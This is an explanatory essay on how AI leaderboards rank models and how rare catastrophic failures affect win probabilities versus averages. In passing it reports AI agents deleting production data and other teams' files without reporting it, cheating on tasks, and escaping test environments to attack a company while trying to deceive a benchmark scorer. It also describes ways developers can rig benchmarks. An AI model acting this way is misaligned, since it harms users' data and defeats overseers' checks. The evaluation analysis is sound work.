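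Four AI models with these score distributions would form the same circle. Model A would score slightly higher than B in two-thirds of runs and 0 in the rest, so its probability of superiority over B would be 2/3 even though it would have the lowest mean of the four.

Mean scores can't form a circle, because each model's mean is a single number that doesn't depend on its rivals. If A's mean is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. Put another way, the gaps around a circle cancel:

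$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_B-\mu_C)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)+(\mu_D-\mu_A)=0,$$

so they can't all be positive. Win probabilities ignore the size of each gap, so nothing forces them to cancel.

If the scores are independent draws, the win probabilities around a circle can't all reach 75%, however many models it contains. A leaderboard that ranked one model above another only when its true win probability was at least 75%, the threshold Bouthillier and colleagues suggested, could therefore never contain a circle, though it would leave many pairs unranked. Comparing models on the same items allows stronger circles. Suppose that on three items, the first model scores 3, 2, 1, the second scores 2, 1, 3, and the third scores 1, 3, 2. Each model beats the next on two of the three items, and the third beats the first on two as well. With 100 models and 100 items, the same pattern gives each model an item win rate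 of 0.99 against the next, although all the models have the same mean score.

### Bradley–Terry ratings

A leaderboard has to put its models in a single order, whether or not they form circles. On Arena (formerly LMArena), a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i one strength, $\beta_i$, and assumes that

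$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed votes most probable. Sorting the models by strength gives the ranking.

The method also works for test scores if each dataset counts as a contest. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, recommends it for this purpose and calls the strength a "merit number". Wainer objects to averages partly because an improvement in accuracy from 96% to 98% means more than one from 76% to 78%. The objection is reasonable, since the first improvement halves the errors, but it applies to counting wins too. If one algorithm scores 78% and 96% on two datasets and another scores 76% and 98%, each wins once, so the two improvements count equally.

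The formula assumes that a model's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its strength and its opponent's, so A's odds against C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, both odds are 2 to 1, and the formula gives A odds of 4 to 1 against C, a win probability of 80%. Efron's dice A, B and C have those same two win rates, but A beats C only 44% of the time.

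Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}},$$

where R is the rating. The invented agents' win probability of 0.64 corresponds to a gap of 100 points, and a win probability of 2/3 to 120 points. Efron's dice can't have such ratings, because each die would have to be 120 points above the next, and therefore 480 points above itself. If every pair of dice meets equally often, the fitted ratings put C about 10 points above B and D, and A about 10 points below them. The model then predicts that A beats B 49% of the time, when the true figure is 67%.

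Readers need to check which scale a paper uses. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale above, but its formulas use powers of e in one place and powers of 10 in another. It reports that the top 50 models on Arena were within 50 points of each other in May 2026, and that the leader would therefore beat the 50th model with probability 0.53. The scale it describes gives 0.57.

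| Rating gap | Win probability with powers of 10 | Win probability with powers of e |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the share of votes a model wins minus the share it loses, instead of rating points. A margin of 0.6 means that the model wins 80% of the time. They also point out that a Bradley–Terry ranking may not put a model first even if it beats every rival. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with 51 votes out of 100, while Y beats Z with 90 out of 100. When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, so Y comes first with 139 wins to X's 102. This seems wrong if the question is which model most people prefer to each alternative, but Y does have the better overall record.

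Votes contain little information about how severe a failure is, whatever formula is used to rank the models. A vote for a slightly better answer counts as much as a vote against a dangerous one. Arena lets users vote that both answers are bad, but Moondra and colleagues leave those votes out when they fit their rankings.

### Mean win rate and HELM

The mean win rate is a simpler way to get a single order. It averages a model's win probability over all its rivals. The best-known leaderboard to use it was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes the original aim as testing every language model the team had access to on a representative set of scenarios (datasets or groups of datasets), with measures ranging from accuracy to toxicity. For each scenario, HELM calculated the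 share of rivals that a model outscored, then averaged these shares over the scenarios. This avoided averaging measures with different scales.

The disadvantage is that a model's position depends on which rivals are included. Efron's dice show how much this can matter. The table gives each die's average win probability over the others, with and without D.

| Die | Mean of faces | Mean win rate with D | Mean win rate without D |
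|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.67 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| **B** | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **C** | 3.33 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Removing D completely reverses the order of the other three. Their means stay the same, of course.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in HELM's real results for 37 models. The top two, an OpenAI model and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a weaker model, Cohere Medium. Perlitz and colleagues explain that a model benefits from having a slightly worse relative on the leaderboard because it beats that relative on every scenario, while other strong models beat the relative on only some. They expect this to happen regularly because developers often release a model in several sizes.

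They illustrate it with two models that score 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8 on three tasks, and a weaker one that scores 9, 9, 9. Adding a second copy of the weaker model takes the example one step further:

| | Average score | No weaker models | One weaker model | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model scoring 10, 10, 10** | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| **Model scoring 12, 12, 8** | 10.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

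The model that scores 12, 12, 8 beats every other model on two tasks out of three but still drops to second place. A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly damaged copies of its own model. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect such deliberate cheating, but they think a good benchmark should reward only better results.

A developer could also raise its model's rank by withholding a bad result, because HELM averaged a model's win rates over only the scenarios for which the model had a score. Suppose one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios, and a rival has 0.8 on all three. Withholding the third result raises the first model's mean win rate from 0.6 to 0.9, which puts it ahead of the rival. An average of scores would have the same weakness if it skipped missing results.

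Perlitz and colleagues also estimated how much HELM's ranking depended on its choice of 16 scenarios, by repeatedly drawing 16 scenarios from the list with replacement. Two models at the top of the ranking swapped places in 22% of the draws. Counting every dataset separately, instead of grouping them into scenarios, reduced this to 14%. They concluded that discussing which model was best on HELM was pointless. Some of this instability comes from having so few scenarios and would also affect a ranking based on average scores.

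Stanford has since changed the rule. HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard launched in March 2025, ranks models by mean score. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that Stanford made the change because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small variations in scenario scores. The change was also easier to make than it would have been for the original HELM, because HELM Capabilities, according to Stanford CRFM, has only five scenarios, and four of them are scored by some form of accuracy. Stanford's later leaderboards for long documents and for Arabic also report mean scores. According to the project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, so the rule is unlikely to change again.

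### Which ranking is hardest to rig?

Gordienko and colleagues found that the mean win rate is harder to manipulate by training a model on the test questions. They treated a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Training on a task's questions is then like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot. For each model, they calculated the fewest tasks its developer would have to cheat on to move it into first place.

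They applied this to 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. Besides the average, the median and the mean win rate, they tested pairwise majority, which puts one model above another if it does at least as well on half or more of the tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
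|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The average score is easier to rig than the mean win rate because it depends on the size of a gain. A jump from 0.4 to 1 on one leaked subject makes up for trailing by 0.06 on ten subjects. Under the mean win rate, the same jump only moves the model to first place on that subject, and the size of its lead doesn't count.

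The comparison assumes that a model gets a perfect score on every task it trained on, with no effect on the others. If cheating produced smaller gains, the average would be harder to rig, while the win-based rules would be unaffected as long as the model still came first on those tasks. The difference between the rules is also smaller for models already close to the top, which have the most to gain. On MMLU, cheating on five subjects or fewer would be enough for about three of the 22 models to reach the top under the average, and for one under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, it would be enough for about 1% of models under the average and about 0.5% under the mean win rate.

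Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem for both benchmarks. Their results don't contradict those of Perlitz and colleagues, who considered a different kind of manipulation. The mean win rate makes it harder to reach the top by leaking test questions, but easier to do so by adding weak copies.

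### Should there be one ranking?

Moondra and colleagues object to any single ranking of language models. They analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. A single Bradley–Terry ranking gave the model that won the vote at least a 70% chance of winning in only about one vote in ten. They also report that 72% of the votes cancel out against another user's opposite vote on the same pair of models (the figure in the abstract is nearly two-thirds).

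Neither figure shows that the ranking is misleading. If 64 out of 100 users prefer one model and 36 prefer the other, 36 votes on each side cancel, 72 in total. A typical split of 64 to 36 would explain the result even if groups of users did not systematically disagree. Confident predictions are also rarer because Arena tends to match models of similar strength, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge.

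The differences between languages are better evidence. When Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings for families of languages, the overall top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, one of those five, ranked last of the 52 models in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic. Some of this movement is probably noise, since a group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking. But ratings within language groups were much more spread out than ratings within random groups of votes, which suggests some of the differences are real.

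They propose publishing a small set of rankings instead of one. Five rankings "cover" 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking at the same threshold. This comparison overstates the advantage of the set, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. If the set contained just a ranking and its exact reverse, one of the two would rank the winner higher in every vote, but the pair wouldn't help anyone choose a model.

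Khalaf and colleagues suggest a mix of models instead of a ranking. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen, such that the chosen model wins at least half the time on average against any rival. Such a lottery always exists, even when the models beat one another in a circle. For Efron's dice, one solution is to toss a coin between B and D. B beats A a third of the time and D beats A two thirds of the time, for an average of one half, and against C the two figures are swapped. However, the coin toss has a mean of 3 and C has a mean of 3.33, so someone who adds up points over many rolls should choose C.

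Maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. In an example from the paper, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%, so their preferences form a cycle. If English speakers are 51% of the voters, the lottery always chooses model 1. If their share is 49%, it chooses model 1 and model 3 with probability 0.495 each, and model 2 with probability 0.01.

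A robust lottery reduces this sensitivity by using the probabilities that give the best result under the least favourable mix of voters. On Arena votes split by language, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust lottery split it among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the worst-off language group and lowered it modestly in the best-off groups. The results were also more stable, as the difference in win rate between the votes used for fitting and new votes fell from about 6 percentage points to 2.

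Unlike the mean win rate, a robust lottery doesn't reward developers for adding weaker versions of their own models, because doing so leaves the probability of every other developer's model unchanged. But the "worst case" is only the group of users with the lowest win rate. The method still counts votes within each group, so it protects users of less common languages better than it protects anyone from rare catastrophic failures.

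### How often do circles occur?

Win probabilities can't form a circle when scores are pass/fail or normally distributed, because the model with the higher mean is then always more likely to win, as shown earlier. There also can't be a circle in which each model's score distribution stochastically dominates the next.

Circles seem to be uncommon at the top of real leaderboards. On both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, Gordienko and colleagues found a model that won more tasks than it lost against every rival. The ordinary maximal lottery for Arena also selected a single model, which means that no rival beat it in the pooled votes. Neither result rules out circles among lower-ranked models, of which BIG-Bench Hard has 4,506. Khalaf and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that preferences between language models are often circular.

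The Rasch model offers some indirect evidence. It has the same formula as Bradley–Terry but matches AI models against questions instead of each other, giving each model one ability and each question one difficulty. Stanford CRFM fitted it to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer held back from the fitting, it gave the correct one a higher predicted chance of being right about 83% of the time. A single number per model therefore works fairly well, although much of this accuracy may come from the question difficulties rather than the model abilities. On one dataset Stanford CRFM examined, ranking models by ability gave the same order as ranking them by average score.

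If circles are rare, a single ranking is easier to defend, but adding weaker models can still change the order when models are ranked by mean win rate. This happened in the example with scores of 12, 12, 8, which had no circle. Circles are most plausible among models whose graded scores are distributed very differently, such as a steady model and one that usually does slightly better but sometimes fails outright.

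## How far can a rare catastrophe move a win probability, and how far an average?

If a share e of a model's runs turn out differently, its win probability changes by at most e, however bad the new results are. Its mean score changes by e times the average change in those runs' scores, so one rare kind of disaster can outweigh everything else the model does. This can happen only if a disaster scores far below an ordinary failure, and on many AI tests it doesn't.

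### The bound and its proof

Take a random run of model A and a random run of model B. Let c(a, b) be A's credit for the comparison: 1 if its score a is higher than B's score b, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if a is lower. The win probability θ is the mean of this credit. Now suppose that something changes the result in a share e of A's runs, and write A′ for the score after the change. Then

$$\theta' - \theta = E\big[c(A',B) - c(A,B)\big].$$

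In a run that didn't change, the difference in brackets is 0. In a run that did, it lies between −1 and 1, because credit can't go above 1 or below 0. Only a share e of the runs changed, so

$$|\theta' - \theta| \le e.$$

The proof doesn't require independent draws, so the bound also holds for the item win rate. It holds for the mean win rate too, which averages win probabilities over several rivals.

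θ falls by the full e only if every affected run goes from a certain win to a certain loss. In the more usual case, a disaster can strike any run and always loses the comparison. The new win probability is then (1 − e)θ, so it falls by eθ.

The same steps for the mean give

$$\mu' - \mu = E[A' - A] = -eL,$$

where L is the average number of points lost in the affected runs. The proof for θ worked because credit has a floor and a ceiling. L has no limit unless the scale imposes one.

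### One disaster in 1,000 runs

The invented agents A and B have mean scores of 75 and 70, and A's win probability is 0.638. Suppose each run of A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the user's data, while B never does so. The evaluator gives each of these disasters a score, which may be far below zero. A's mean is then 0.999 × 75 plus a thousandth of that score.

| Value of a run that destroys the data | A's mean | A's lead over B | A's win probability |
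|---|---|---|---|
| No such runs | 75 | 5 | 0.6382 |
| 0 | 74.925 | 4.925 | 0.6375 |
| −1,000 | 73.925 | 3.925 | 0.6375 |
| −4,925 | 70 | 0 | 0.6375 |
| −100,000 | −25.075 | −95.075 | 0.6375 |

If the catastrophe scores −100,000, A's mean drops from 75 to about −25, but its win probability θ drops by less than 0.001. An estimate of θ from 100 scores per agent has a standard error of about 0.039, about sixty times this drop. On the Elo scale, A's lead of roughly 100 points would shrink by half a point.

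B would be ahead on win probability only if A destroyed the data in more than about 22% of its runs, because (1 − 0.22) × 0.638 is about 0.5.

The curve of net wins at every margin, from the discussion of when the two measures disagree, shows why the disaster moves the average far more than the win probability. A's ordinary runs still contribute an area of just under 5 points. The disaster adds a strip below zero that is only 0.001 high but about 100,000 points long, so its area is −100. The win probability depends on the curve's height at a margin of zero, where such a thin strip makes almost no difference.

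A scores around 75 in 999 runs out of 1,000, so its mean of −25 doesn't describe a typical run. If both agents do 100 tasks, A's total is higher about 90% of the time, because A usually finishes them without a disaster. With 1,000 tasks, this falls to about 37%.

### The break-even severity

The figure of −100,000 is arbitrary, and a user may have no idea whether it is right. To choose between the agents, the user only needs to know which side of the break-even value the disaster falls on. Setting the two means equal gives

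$$(1-e)\mu_A + ex = \mu_B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \mu_A - \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{e},$$

where x is the value of a disaster. For these agents, x = 75 − 5/0.001 = −4,925. A disaster of that value costs 5,000 points compared with an ordinary run, which is A's lead of 5 points multiplied by the 1,000 runs between disasters. So the user has to decide whether 5 extra points on each of 1,000 tasks would make up for one destroyed database.

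The break-even value depends heavily on how often A has disasters. It is −425 if they happen once in 100 runs, and about −5 million if they happen once in a million. If B also has disasters, the break-even value depends on the difference between the two rates. Suppose B destroys the data once in 2,000 runs. A's disaster rate is then only one in 2,000 higher than B's, and the break-even value roughly doubles, to −9,920.

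### When the scale stops at zero

Now suppose the evaluator keeps the original 0-to-100 scale and gives the destroyed database a 0. A's mean falls by 0.075 points, and A still leads by 4.925. The average takes into account the size of every difference in score, but on this scale the score doesn't reflect the size of the disaster.

If a scale spans R points, changing a fraction e of runs can move the mean by at most eR. On a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is e, the same as for a win probability. A bounded scale therefore limits how far a rare catastrophe can move the average, a weakness the win probability has on every scale.

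The average is still more sensitive than the win probability in this example. If disasters score 0, A loses its lead in the mean once they happen in 6.7% of runs, and its lead in win probability once they happen in 22%. But even if A destroyed a database in one run out of 16, which no one would want, its mean score would still be slightly higher than B's.

Many AI benchmarks have bounded scales, including every pass/fail test and L2-Bench, which sets negative scores to 0. An evaluator who wants an average to reflect catastrophic failures has to allow low enough scores for them and decide how low those scores should be.

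### Who sets the price?

The harm from a failure depends on both what the agent did and where it did it. In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa (2026) reports for the French site Numerama that the founder of PocketOS said an AI agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. The same command would have done no damage on disposable data in a test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season. Both losses depended on what the agent could reach, and presumably on whether there was a backup. An evaluator who sees an agent delete a dummy database has to estimate what a real one would have been worth.

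Sorting failures into grades is easier than pricing them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, and a language model rated the harm in each one:

| Grade | Meaning | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
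| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |
| Unrated | Rating missing or unreadable | 0.7% |

These are unverified complaints by users, so the table can't tell us how often an agent causes severe harm. It does show how much variety a single "fail" can cover. It also lets us see how far an average depends on the prices. Suppose negligible incidents cost nothing and we price the other three grades in different ways:

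| Price of a minor, significant and severe incident | Share of total harm from severe incidents |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 16% |
| 1, 10 and 100 | 62% |
| 1, 100 and 10,000 | 95% |

The prices in the top row have the same ratios as the severity weights that Rabanser and colleagues used. With those prices, an average would mostly reflect minor and significant incidents. With the prices in the bottom row, an average of the same reports would almost entirely reflect the 121 severe incidents.

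Two honest evaluators could rank the same models differently by average score because they weighted disasters differently, which is a real objection to using the average. But a win probability also relies on a choice of weights. It counts every loss equally, so a destroyed database counts the same as a slightly worse answer, which hardly any user would accept. When an evaluator states the weights behind an average, readers can at least disagree with them. An evaluator can also publish the number of failures in each grade of severity and leave the weighting to the people who would suffer the harm.

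The rate of disasters can be as hard to determine as how much harm to assign to each one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

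Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access. After finding a fourth in a set that this search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe. The rate is about one in 47,000 if we count only the tests in the original search, and one in 120 million if we count all the transcripts. For a model with a 5-point lead, the break-even loss would be 235,000 points at the higher rate and 600 million at the lower one. The higher rate is more relevant to someone who plans to use a model for similar cybersecurity work, though neither is a rate for a single model. Even the higher rate could change the win probability by at most 0.00002.

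### An experiment with damaged text

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested how rare, large errors affect rankings. They used the outputs of six methods on CEval, a benchmark with 488 examples in which the task is to rewrite a text so that its emotional tone is reversed. For each method they made a damaged copy of its outputs by adding long random strings to 5% of the texts. They then ranked the six originals and the six copies together, using four measures:

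- Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference text.
- Word error rate does the same with whole words, as a share of the reference's length.
- The chrF score measures how many short character sequences the output shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Bradley–Terry strengths here count each tie as half a win.

Levtsov and Ustalov used average precision to measure how well each ranking placed the originals above the copies. For each original, they calculated the share of entries ranked at or above it that were originals, then averaged the six shares. The result is 1 if all six originals come first.

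Because a low distance is good, the scores should be sorted with the lowest distances first. Sorting the paper's scores this way gives the two distances values of 0.87 and 0.84, the best of the four. The published values are 0.37 and 0.38, the worst of the four, and sorting the same scores with the highest distances first reproduces them.

| Measure | Published average precision | With better scores first | Rank of Llama 2's outputs out of 12, original and damaged |
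|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.37 | 0.87 | 4th and 9th |
| Word error rate | 0.38 | 0.84 | 4th and 10th |
| chrF | 0.66 | 0.66 | 5th and 6th |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.69 | 3rd and 5th |

The corrected values match the paper's text, which says that the damaged copies fell to near the bottom when ranked by the two distances, while the chrF and pairwise rankings stayed largely stable.

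The results fit the bound that damage to 5% of the outputs can't move any item win rate by more than 0.05. An original model ties with its damaged copy on 95% of the texts and wins the rest, so its item win rate against the copy is only 0.525. Edit distance has no upper limit, so the same damage can move its average much more. Llama 2's average distance rose from 274 to 438, so the damaged texts moved an average of roughly 3,300 edits further from their references.

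The chrF score hardly changed, even though it isn't a count of wins. This is probably because it depends mainly on whether an output contains the right text, and the random strings didn't remove any of that text. So switching from a win count to an ordinary score doesn't help if the damage barely changes the score.

Levtsov and Ustalov ran a similar experiment with nine classifiers that detect toxic comments. The copies made the same mistakes as the originals, but with full confidence. Average precision was 0.86 for the average error, 0.94 for the area under the ROC curve, 0.59 to 0.66 for Bradley–Terry, and 0.50 for F1. F1 is a common accuracy measure that depends only on the final yes-or-no decision, so each copy had exactly the same F1 score as its original.

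### Is it good to ignore rare errors?

Levtsov and Ustalov see the stability of pairwise rankings as partly a strength, because ordinary scores can underestimate a strong model that makes rare but significant errors. Pairwise comparisons can still identify such a model as promising. They also warn that a 5% error rate can be a substantial difference, and recommend either filtering out extreme cases or using several measures.

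Their favourable reading makes sense for a developer looking for a model to improve. If a model writes the best summaries but adds garbage to one in twenty because of a fault in how the program ends its output, the developer can fix the fault and keep the model. Ranking models by average edit distance could put this one near the bottom and hide its promise.

It makes much less sense for someone who will use the model as it is. They get the bad summaries along with the good ones, and if the rare error is a deleted database, the quality of the other runs may not make up for it. Filtering out extreme cases before comparing the models would be worse, because it removes the evidence that a safety evaluation is meant to collect. An evaluator who does filter them should report the number and severity of the excluded cases next to the ranking.

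Random strings are also a mild failure, because a reader can see them and ask for another answer. The experiment is good evidence about how the measures respond to rare errors, but it doesn't show how much such errors should count, which depends on whether they can be fixed and whom they harm in the meantime.

### Failures that never enter the comparison

Some rankings drop failed runs before counting wins. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 language models by the running time, memory use and energy consumption of the programs they write in seven programming languages. It compares two models only on problems that both solved in the same language, and fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. A program that gives a wrong answer, crashes or doesn't compile counts only towards a separate pass rate.

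Leaving out failed programs is a sensible way to measure speed, because a program that doesn't work has no meaningful running time. Rua and colleagues argue that any penalty for failure would be arbitrary. They also publish the pass rates, and 12 of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the problems in the larger of the two problem sets. But anyone who reads only the speed ranking could be misled. Suppose model X writes the faster program on 90 problems and fails on the other 10, while model Y solves all 100. X wins all 90 comparisons, so its win probability is 1. If its failures counted as losses, it would be 0.9.

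PerfArena applies a similar rule to accepted programs. If a program crashes or runs out of time on some of the test cases used to measure its speed, PerfArena leaves those cases out and averages over the rest, as long as at least one succeeded. A program could therefore look fast because its slowest case never finished and was left out of the average.

Discarding failed runs would do more harm in a safety test. An agent that deletes its working environment may leave nothing for the grader to examine, and an evaluator might discard the run as a technical error. If such runs are rare, discarding them barely affects the win probability, which would have counted them only as a few more losses, but it could remove the results that matter most to an average on an open-ended scale.

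### When both models fail

A win probability can also miss how much worse one kind of disaster is than another. Suppose A and B each have a disaster once in 1,000 runs, worth −100,000 for A and −1,000 for B. A's mean is −25.1 and B's is 68.9. If we swap the two disaster values, A's mean becomes 73.9 and B's becomes −30.1.

The probability of superiority is about 0.638 in both cases. A disaster of either size loses to every ordinary run, so the sizes matter only when a comparison pairs two disasters. With independent draws, that happens once in a million comparisons. The item win rate can be slightly more sensitive, because both agents might fail on the same difficult item. But even if their disasters always coincided, swapping the values would change the item win rate by only 0.001.

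On a pass/fail test the difference disappears completely, because two failures always tie.

### Rare successes

The bound also applies to rare successes. Suppose A has no disasters, but once in 1,000 runs it produces something worth 100,000 points, such as a new drug candidate that works. Its mean rises from 75 to about 175, but its win probability rises by less than 0.0004, because A would have won most of the comparisons involving those runs anyway.

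A win probability ignores how valuable a win is, which for some purposes is a serious loss of information. A research team might use an agent that fails on almost every attempt if its occasional successes are valuable enough, but a win probability would favour a rival that reliably produces something mediocre. In other cases, such as the James Bond game that dominated some Atari averages, an extreme score has no such value, yet a win probability treats it the same way.

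### Cheating rates

Failure rates in real safety tests are often small, and a win probability makes the differences between them look negligible. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a test that measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%.

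If we count a run without cheating as a pass, the pass rates are 99.2% and 95.9%. On a pass/fail test, θ is a half plus half the difference, so GPT-6.2 Astra's win probability over Fable 5.2 is

$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.992 - 0.959) = 0.5165,$$

or about 51.7%. This looks like a near tie, although one model cheated about five times as often as the other. Even a model that never cheated would have a win probability of only 0.504 over GPT-6.2 Astra. The averages also look close when we write them as pass rates. For rare failures, the ratio of the failure rates is usually more informative, because the expected harm is proportional to the rate if each failure does equal damage. If these rates held in ordinary use, a company running a million tasks would expect 8,000 cases of cheating from one model and 41,000 from the other.

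The rates are uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2's true rate could lie anywhere in that range, GPT-6.2 Astra's win probability would be between 0.502 and 0.535, before allowing for uncertainty in GPT-6.2 Astra's own rate.

Cheating isn't itself a catastrophe, even though Gray Swan lists this test under "loss of control", one of its four areas of catastrophic risk. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The other team could lose some time, or a great deal of work if they couldn't recreate the file. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while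 looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. If an agent did something that serious in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the cheating rate would rise no more than it did for the deleted file.

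## Can pairwise comparison be repaired by margins or by ranking severe failures first?

Medical statisticians met the same problem in trials that record deaths together with milder events. A heart-failure trial often measures the time until a patient dies or is hospitalized, whichever happens first. Pocock, Ariti and colleagues pointed out in *The win ratio* (2012) that the first event is often the less important one. In EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of the drug empagliflozin, 463 patients died of cardiovascular causes, but the main analysis did not count 148 of those deaths because the patients had already been hospitalized for heart failure (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, 2024).

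Statisticians have proposed two repairs that still compare patients in pairs. One ignores any difference smaller than a set margin, and the other compares the most severe outcome first. For AI models, a large enough margin lets catastrophes decide the comparison but discards all the ordinary results. Ranking catastrophes first keeps the ordinary results, which then outweigh any rare catastrophe.

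### Counting only large differences

Marc Buyse proposed generalised pairwise comparison in *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem* (2010). Like the Mann-Whitney test, it compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other, but the investigator decides what counts as a win. If the margin is 10 points, a patient wins by scoring more than 10 points higher, and pairs within 10 points are ties. The result, called the net benefit or win difference, is the share of wins minus the share of losses. With a margin of zero, it equals Cliff's delta.

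The invented agents A and B show what a margin does. As before, A destroys the user's data once in 1,000 runs, and the evaluator scores that run at −100,000.

| Margin | A's wins minus its losses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 50 | −0.05% |
| 100 or more | −0.1% |

B takes the lead at a margin somewhere between 45 and 50 points. Once the margin reaches 100, ordinary runs always tie with each other, because their scores all lie between 0 and 100. Only a catastrophe can then decide a pair. If A has catastrophes at rate $e_A$ and B at rate $e_B$, and all catastrophes are equally bad, A's win difference is

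$$e_B(1-e_A)-e_A(1-e_B)=e_B-e_A.$$

The first product is the chance that only B has a catastrophe, and the second is the chance that only A does. Subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between the two catastrophe rates, which an evaluator could have calculated without comparing any pairs.

This puts the safer agent first, but B would still be ahead even if it scored 0 on every ordinary task and A scored 100. The size of a catastrophe also stops mattering once it exceeds the margin, so −1,000 counts the same as −100,000. The average doesn't require choosing a margin because, as shown earlier, it adds up the win differences at all margins.

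The choice of margin may matter less in trials. In EMPULSE, another trial of empagliflozin, the investigators counted a difference on a symptom questionnaire only if it was at least 5 points. They also tried counting any difference and using margins of 2, 10 and 15 points, and the P-value hardly changed. Pocock and colleagues suspect that the choice usually makes little difference. That is plausible when small and large differences favour the same treatment, but between A and B, small differences favour one agent and large differences favour the other.

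At least one AI evaluation has used something like a margin. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. They could rate an answer "somewhat better" or "much better". Both ratings counted as wins in the main analysis, but only "much better" counted in a stricter one.

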